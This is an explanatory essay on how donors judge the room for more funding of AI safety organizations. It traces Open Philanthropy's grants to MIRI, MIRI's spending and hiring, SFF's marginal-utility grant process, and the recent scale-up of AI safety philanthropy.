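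Others thought the field was short of people. In *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015), the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours called a cause talent-constrained if one more paid worker with a particular skill would achieve much more than a donation equal to that worker's salary. It thought AI safety fitted this description because two research centers had just raised large grants and might not find enough talented researchers to fill their positions. It also knew of major funders, some of them billionaires, who wanted to support safety researchers but thought there were too few. 80,000 Hours argued that higher salaries would not help much because the skills took many years to learn and few people were interested.

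Vipul Naik suggested that such organizations might simply be paying too little, according to Effective Altruism Concepts' *Talent constraints vs funding constraints*. Peter Hurford had objected in August 2015 to earlier advice from 80,000 Hours that only about 15 percent of altruistic graduates should aim to earn money to donate. He had been trying to raise money for several projects in effective altruism, the movement many of these donors belonged to, and people kept telling him they were surprised that nobody had funded the projects yet. His examples show that small projects could still lack money, but they do not settle whether this was true in AI safety. 80,000 Hours added a note in 2019 that naming the specific skills a problem needed was more useful than talking about talent in general.

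An organization can be short of both talent and money. MIRI may be short of talent by the 80,000 Hours definition, in that a good researcher is worth far more to it than a year's salary, and still have room for more funding if it can use the money to find one. Its spending in 2018 gave some evidence on whether it could.

### Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant

In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 and published what is probably the fullest analysis of an AI safety group's room for more funding. It reported that MIRI had a budget of about $2 million a year and held $2.4 to $2.6 million in reserve, enough for more than a year. MIRI expected to spend $1.8 to $2 million in 2016 and to receive $1.6 to $2 million without Open Philanthropy's help, so it could continue roughly as it was.

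Soares also said how much would be enough. With a budget of $3 to $4 million a year and two years of reserves, he would spend no more time on fundraising. That budget would pay for nine core researchers, four to eight supporting researchers, and staff for operations, fundraising and security. The middle of each range gives an annual gap of

$3.5 million − $1.8 million = $1.7 million

Two years of reserves at the larger budget would come to $7 million, about $4.5 million more than MIRI held. MIRI would put any money beyond this into prizes for solving open technical questions in AI safety, for which it wanted $5 million. Spending on prizes did not depend on hiring, but a donor would have to judge the prizes separately from the research team.

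Open Philanthropy considered a two-year grant of about $1.5 million a year. That sum would have filled a large part of the gap and paid for four to six additional full-time researchers. Open Philanthropy declined mainly because it doubted the value of the research they would do.

Open Philanthropy had examined MIRI's research at length. MIRI chose five recent papers and results for review. Open Philanthropy asked it to favor work by newer staff, which was a better guide to what an additional hire would contribute. Four technical advisors, including Dario Amodei and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, and eight outside academics reviewed the work. Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. The reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the whole output to what an intelligent,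 unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisors also agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, led to transformative AI within 20 years.

MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made substantial progress, the reviewers would probably not be impressed without much more time for discussion. If MIRI was right, the poor reviews are weak evidence about the quality of its research. But the outside reviewer of one paper found it technically impressive, so poor reviews were not inevitable. A donor who set the reviews aside would still have needed another reason to think the research was good, and Open Philanthropy saw no compelling alternative way to measure progress.

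Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 partly because of this uncertainty. MIRI had worked on the problem for years when few others did, and Christiano, who had thought about it longest of the advisors, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy also credited MIRI with explaining early on why it is hard to give an AI system the right values, and with bringing more researchers into the field. Part of the grant paid for the staff time spent on the review. MIRI's room for more funding also counted in its favor, because it could use the money for work on AI risk immediately.

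Open Philanthropy thought it could make a case for any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It chose the one that best signaled its attitude, rather than basing the amount on MIRI's room for more funding. It saw substantial value in MIRI but did not want to endorse it by meeting its full needs. GiveWell had advised Good Ventures to leave funding gaps partly open at charities it admired so that other donors would keep giving, but Open Philanthropy left most of MIRI's gap open because it had doubts about MIRI.

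### The grants of 2017 to 2020

Open Philanthropy had expected to reassess MIRI in depth after two years, but it increased its support sooner, granting $3.75 million over three years in October 2017. It had received a very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before they are proved or disproved. The reviewer was a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation, and Open Philanthropy had found nobody else of that standing who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's work. It remained skeptical overall but now saw a stronger case that the research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable. It had also made more grants in the field since 2016, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement. It now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

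Open Philanthropy filled more of a gap it already knew about because the evidence about MIRI's quality had improved. Changes in MIRI's needs don't explain the increase. The questions of quality and room for more funding should interact this way, although the decision relied heavily on a single reviewer's opinion.

Open Philanthropy explained its later grants much more briefly. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) records a grant of $2,652,500 over two years, including money added that November. A committee set the figure by combining its members' judgments, and Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the pros and cons much as before. It gave the same explanation in 2020 for a grant of $7,703,750, the largest MIRI had ever received. MIRI (2020) calculated that, with the rest of the 2019 grant, this came to $4.38 million a year for two years, or roughly 60 percent of its predicted budgets.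 Open Philanthropy did not estimate on either grant page how many researchers the money would add or what MIRI would have done without it, so the public can check the reasoning behind the $7,703,750 grant far less easily than the reasoning behind the earlier $500,000 grant.

### Whether MIRI carried out its growth plans

At the end of 2017, *MIRI 2017 fundraiser and strategy update* (2017) announced a goal of hiring about ten research staff over two years, mostly software engineers for new research directions. MIRI had previously planned to grow slowly to between 13 and 17 researchers and stop there, but it now thought it could pass that size, partly because engineers were easier to find than mathematicians who could work independently. The highest fundraising target was $1.25 million, enough to hire about twice as fast as planned while keeping a runway of 18 months. MIRI also suggested that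 this might be a good year for longtime donors to consider other projects, though it knew of none it thought better.

MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018) reported that 358 donors gave $2,504,625, twice the highest target. Many of the gifts were in cryptocurrency, and cryptocurrency prices were high that December. MIRI now had far more money than it had planned for, and its spending rose well above its projections.

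| Year | MIRI's projection | What it spent |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $1.83 million | $1.73 million |
| 2017 | $2.1 to $2.5 million | About $2.1 million |
| 2018 | $2.8 million | Just over $3.75 million |
| 2019 | $3.5 million in 2017, raised to $4.4 to $5.5 million in 2018 | About $6 million |
| 2020 | $6.4 to $7.4 million | Slightly above $7.4 million |

MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) explains how MIRI spent the extra money in 2018. It spent about $300,000 securing, renovating and furnishing a new office, and about $170,000 on nine research interns. It also ran eight free workshops that introduced computer scientists and programmers to AI risk, and raised the salaries of some staff who earned well below market rates. MIRI (2018) concluded that it could turn unexpected money into very valuable work, but did not promise to do so again.

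MIRI's hiring grew more slowly than its spending. By May 2019 it had added three researchers since the 2017 fundraiser. Only one participant in the 2018 workshops had joined full-time, though about ten more had good prospects of joining within a year. By December 2019 MIRI had added eight researchers, and a ninth was due to start in February. This was close to its goal of ten, but MIRI spent about 70 percent more in 2019 than its 2017 projection for successful hiring. This partly supports Naik's suggestion, since better pay and more recruitment did bring in people, but these measures cost considerably more than MIRI had expected.

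MIRI's 2018 fundraiser shows how much a funding gap can depend on how reserves are counted. MIRI expected to spend $4.8 million in 2019 and had raised about $4.3 million so far in 2018, so it set its main target at the difference, $500,000. A higher target of $1.2 million would cover spending of $5.5 million. MIRI raised $946,981 from 345 donors. But it already held about 18 months of reserves, or roughly $7.2 million at the expected rate of spending. GiveWell subtracts money in hand when it calculates a gap, and by that method MIRI had no gap for 2019. Reserves do help an employer promise people stable jobs, much as the Against Malaria Foundation needed cash in hand to negotiate for bednet distributions. Still, MIRI would probably not have to spend an additional donated dollar until 2020 or later.

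The research went worse than the hiring. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) quotes Soares as writing that the work begun in 2017 that had most excited him had "largely failed". He did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Some of the staff hired for this work left, while others tried to rescue it or looked for new approaches.

This outcome does not confirm Open Philanthropy's 2016 doubts, which were about Agent Foundations. Donors had little chance to judge the newer work because MIRI kept most of it private. A risky project can also have been a reasonable bet even if it fails. But the outcome shows that hiring close to the planned number of people was a poor guide to whether the money would produce the intended research.

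Money was not MIRI's immediate obstacle in 2020. It received $4.38 million that year from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (another AI safety funder) and about $1.1 million from other donors. It held no formal fundraiser that winter and said it would make its case to donors once its plans were more solid. Murray had given Karnofsky much the same answer in 2011. MIRI later shifted toward policy and outreach, which it explained in *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* (2024), and ran a fundraiser in 2025.

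## How AI safety funders judge room for more funding now

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) comes closest to drawing an organization's room for more funding as a graph. It runs grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who spoke to Karnofsky in 2011, and recruits evaluators, called recommenders, for each round. For each application, a recommender estimates how much good the next dollar would do at each possible grant size. SFF calls this estimate a marginal utility function. It normally falls as the grant grows, because an applicant spends the first money on its best plans.

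The recommenders discuss the applications and revise their curves during the round. Tallinn also draws curves for the recommenders themselves, which determine how much he relies on each one. An algorithm then gives the recommenders turns at distributing money and uses their curves to determine where it goes (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

### A worked example

This example is invented and has only one recommender. Let x be the amount an organization has received so far, in millions of dollars. The next dollar is worth 10 − 5x at organization A and 6 − 2x at organization B.

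At first all the money goes to A, whose first dollar is worth 10 against 6 at B. Once A has $0.8 million, its next dollar is also worth only 6, and from then on the recommender gives to both and keeps the two values equal. Suppose the budget is $1.5 million, of which A gets *a* and B gets the rest:

10 − 5a = 6 − 2(1.5 − a)

This gives a = 1, so A receives $1 million and B receives $0.5 million. The next dollar is then worth 5 at either organization. No other split does more good, because moving money between them would replace uses worth at least 5 with uses worth at most 5.

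If money is ample, the donor's bar determines the grants instead of the budget.

| Bar | Room at A | Room at B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $1.2 million | $1 million |
| 2 | $1.6 million | $2 million |

A is the better place for a first dollar at any bar, but B has more room for funding at the lower bar. The best split of new money can also be very different from that of the original budget. If a donor adds $0.7 million to that budget, which is enough to bring both organizations down to 4, $0.5 million of it should go to B.

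A straight falling line, on which each extra dollar is worth less than the last, would not fit every organization. In 2013, the Against Malaria Foundation could probably have done more good per dollar with another $30 million than with another $3 million.

### What the curves produced in 2025

Twelve recommenders took part in the 2025 round, six on the main track and three each on tracks about freedom and fairness. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists recommendations totaling $34.33 million, far more than the $10 to $20 million SFF had estimated. The 2024 round also exceeded its estimate of $5 to $15 million, reaching $19.86 million, according to SFF's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. Tallinn evidently does not treat the estimates as firm budgets.

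Of the $1,607,000 recommended for MIRI, $1,561,000 came from the three Freedom Track recommenders and $46,000 from the six on the main track, who included MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, and its president, Nate Soares. An organization's recommended funding can therefore depend heavily on who draws the curves.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) then simulated the round with more money. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists how much more each organization would receive if the budget grew by $5 million or $15 million. The organizations include MIRI, the research nonprofit Forethought, and Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR), which tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

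| Organization | Recommended in 2025 | Extra with $5 million more | Extra with $15 million more |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $1,607,000 | $30,000 | $160,000 |
| Forethought | $103,000 | $80,000 | $170,000 |
| METR | $548,000 | $220,000 | $1,210,000 |

MIRI is in the position of organization A. It had already received the larger grant in the round, so the recommenders valued its next dollar less than a dollar elsewhere. METR had the smaller grant but much more room for additional funding. Part of METR's jump in the last column may come from the method, since SFF divided the final $10 million among the recommenders by a simpler rule.

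These figures look more exact than the judgments behind them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) currently guarantees consideration to applicants who have already won a Speculation Grant, a quick early grant from someone trusted by Tallinn or an SFF advisor. Recommenders must at least skim all of these applications, but they don't have to evaluate each one fully. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) wrote that he had worked far more than the required hours as a recommender and still could not seriously investigate every promising applicant.

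For 2026, SFF expected to distribute $20 to $40 million, including $10 to $20 million through the main track. It also added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, each with its own recommenders, so AI safety groups do not compete with climate groups for the same money.

Lightcone Infrastructure, which helped develop SFF's software, now offers the technology to other donors through Lightcone Commons. Funders who want to support the same project split the cost in proportion to what each is giving in that round. This is meant to stop donors from holding back in the hope that someone else will pay, a problem GiveWell tried to solve for Good Ventures in 2015. Lightcone still warns donors that an organization's room for more funding is often hard to judge.

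### The Long-Term Future Fund's nearly funded grants

The Long-Term Future Fund makes small grants, such as a six-month stipend for independent AI safety research. Its room for more funding consists mostly of applications it would otherwise turn down. In August 2023, the fund published invented but representative grants that it might make, depending on how much it raised over the next six months. In this form of scenario analysis, the fund could not know who would apply, so it had to assume that applications would keep arriving at about the same rate and quality.

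Three months later, the fund described grants it had very narrowly rejected for lack of money, changing the details to protect the applicants. The Long-Term Future Fund's later post, *The grant decision boundary*, also included narrow acceptances. According to the post, more money from donors would pay for projects of roughly similar or slightly lower quality.

Few organizations say so directly what the next dollar would fund. These posts describe the weakest projects a donation is likely to support, whereas charities usually show donors their best work. But because the fund changed some details, outsiders can't check the examples or find out how the projects went. The examples are also a guide only for modest donations, since a gift large enough to fund every project near the cutoff would move the fund on to much weaker ones.

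### Coefficient Giving asks for bigger plans

Coefficient Giving has more trouble spending money well than finding it. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it was on track to commit over $1 billion that year. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of this work says staff time is the main obstacle to doing more. Coefficient has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator.

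Coefficient also encourages its strongest grantees to consider how they could spend more, for example on computing or competitive salaries for top researchers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, is getting $68 million over three years, more than double Coefficient's support over the previous four years. Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, is getting more than $70 million over two years. Coefficient gave its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, to Resolution, a new organization for alignment research.

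Charities tended to tell GiveWell what they thought it wanted to hear, and the risk of this is greater when the funder has asked for a bigger plan. An organization has a strong incentive to produce one, so the plan alone is weak evidence that the money would be well spent. Coefficient says that not every organization should grow and that it will keep refusing many proposals, even good ones. Its results depend on how well its grantmakers can tell sound plans from inflated ones in less time than they used to take.

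Grantmaking has changed a lot since 2016, when one staff member spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda before a $500,000 grant. In 2026 Coefficient approved $10 million for an institute to bring mathematicians into AI safety, led by the Fields Medal winner Jacob Tsimerman. The approval came 12 days after their first conversation. Coefficient thinks AI may transform the world within a few years and organizations need time to hire and plan, so it values money now more than money in two years. If that is right, delay may do more harm than some mistaken grants.

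Coefficient is also trying to create organizations that could use its money. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* calls for people to found AI safety groups and describes top talent as "the bottleneck to progress." Coefficient's *Frequently Asked Questions* for founders gives a grant range of $200,000 to more than $200 million and encourages applicants to budget for competitive pay. Coefficient thus treats the shortage of people partly as something money can fix, much as Vipul Naik suggested a decade earlier.

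### Two appeals from late 2025

Forethought and MIRI both appealed to donors in late 2025. Forethought studies how the world should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI, including how to prevent someone from using AI to seize power (Forethought, *2025 Fundraiser*, 2025). MIRI was holding its first fundraiser in six years, and by then it worked mainly to persuade the public and governments to stop the race to superintelligence (MIRI, 2025).

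| | Forethought | MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| Money in hand | Enough for its baseline budget until mid-December 2026 | $10 million expected at the end of 2025 |
| 2026 budget | $4.1 million baseline, $5.1 million with expansion | $8 million median projection, over $10 million at the upper end |
| Lower target | $2.4 million, for the baseline budget to June 2027 | $6 million, for two years of reserves |
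| Higher target | $3.9 million, for the expansion budget to June 2027 | $10 million, for faster growth with two years of reserves |

Most of the money in both appeals was for later years. Forethought could already pay for nearly all of its baseline budget in 2026, so its gap for that year was a little over $1 million, almost all of it for expansion. That would take it from about 13 full-time staff to 16 and pay for fellowships and events. MIRI arrived at its main target by doubling its expected annual budget and subtracting its reserves:

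2 × $8 million − $10 million = $6 million

MIRI had no funding gap for 2026 alone, since its $10 million in reserves exceeded the $8 million it expected to spend that year. But it wanted two years of reserves so that it could hire and start long projects with confidence. MIRI said funding was part of the reason it was unsure whether to add one or two people to its communications team or many more.

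Forethought made a stronger case than MIRI that a donation would change something soon. It was in the middle of a hiring round, had been impressed by the applicants, and expected to hire at least three researchers, and possibly more, depending partly on funding. MIRI had not yet advertised its new positions. Neither point shows whose work was more valuable.

Forethought only partly explained why larger funders had not filled its gap. It reported that Coefficient Giving and Longview, which advises large donors, had evaluated and endorsed it and were recommending it to donors in their networks, but this leaves open why they did not pay for the expansion themselves. SFF's recommenders were less enthusiastic about giving it more money. Even with $15 million more to distribute, they would have raised Forethought's $103,000 by only $170,000. They had assessed it earlier in the year, before the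 hiring round, and were comparing it with dozens of other applicants.

MIRI's appeal included a $1.6 million matching grant from SFF. Unlike the large donors behind MIRI's earlier matching campaigns, SFF would pay only the part that other donors matched. The first $1.6 million in donations therefore brought MIRI an equal amount from SFF, though Tallinn might have given any unmatched money to another good organization.

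Donors gave just over $1.8 million. With the match, MIRI raised about $3.4 million, a little more than half of its $6 million target. Together with its expected reserves, this was enough for about 20 months of projected spending. MIRI had enough money for 2026, but less room to grow than if it had met the target.

### Can the field absorb much larger sums?

Much more money may be coming. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*). Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity, and the company has pledged 5 percent of its shares (KQED, *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*). Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, projected that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American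 philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI went public (Stan 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). That figure covers every cause, but if only 5 percent went to AI safety, it would be $2 billion a year, about twice what Coefficient expected to commit in 2026.

Those who doubt that the field can spend so much well point first to the small number of grantmakers. Julian Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants. At $1 billion a year, each would be responsible for $17 to $33 million. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new money might take years to reach projects because there are so few grantmakers. 80,000 Hours discloses that Coefficient is its main funder, so this is not a wholly independent second opinion.

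Coefficient also says the field has more promising projects than people to take them on. Peter Favaloro, who made technical AI safety grants there when it was still called Open Philanthropy, said earlier that a shortage of grantmakers had limited its spending. But he also said that when it looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start.

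Mowshowitz's experience, by contrast, suggests that good organizations could use more money. As an SFF recommender, he struggled to find worthy applications in 2021, but by 2024 he found plenty, and in 2025 even more, many from organizations growing beyond what SFF could support. Almost everyone seemed eager to double their staff. He thought Lightcone Infrastructure, his first choice, could use more than ten times its yearly costs of roughly $3 million with excellent results, partly by paying off its mortgage and buying neighboring buildings. The Long-Term Future Fund's narrow rejections also suggest that some good applicants lacked only money, at least in 2023.

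Research groups can also use more money when their experiments need more computing. A lab can buy computing without first finding another researcher, though the research still has to be worth running.

The two sides disagree less than it first appears. A shortage of founders or researchers reduces room for more funding, unless higher pay can bring more of them in. A shortage of grantmakers doesn't reduce what organizations could do with more money, but funders find good plans late or not at all, so they can reject applicants while funds go unspent. Coefficient's growth to $1 billion a year shows that a determined funder can find places to commit far more than before, but not yet that the organizations can spend it well. MIRI nearly met its hiring goal after 2017, but the research it had hired people for largely failed.

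The new money may also disappear. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose something like 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. He suspected that Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, like donors who work at those companies, had much of their wealth tied to AI. If the companies did lose that much, an organization that had relied on these donors to double its staff could lose several donors at once. One commenter replied that this might matter less than it seems, because slower AI progress would make safety funding less urgent. But the organization would still have salaries to pay, so growth financed by AI wealth is a reason to hold larger reserves.

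### The objection to thinking only on the margin

Mowshowitz also objects to judging donations only by what one more dollar will do, which he argues quickly creates bad incentives. An organization can attract money by putting its best work at risk, while one that runs cheaply or first protects its core work appears to need nothing. He tells donors to stop insisting on being the "funder of last resort" and to give partly to recognize exceptional past work. He does not worry much about donors giving an organization somewhat more than it needs, since this frees it from constant fundraising.

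MIRI's reserves illustrate his point. MIRI had saved $10 million by the start of 2026, so it had no funding gap for the year. Without those savings, its gap would have been $8 million. Donors who apply the subtraction mechanically will favor organizations that plan less carefully.

But donors can take incentives into account and still ask what their money changes, because it also changes how organizations expect to be treated. GiveWell used incentive gaps for this purpose in 2015. Rewarding past work also has a drawback if the money then sits unused, as much of the Against Malaria Foundation's did in 2013. Mowshowitz accounts for this in his guide for donors by rating each organization's need for money separately from his confidence in it. He gave the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the course of AI, his highest level of confidence, but listed the funding it needed as "None Right Now".
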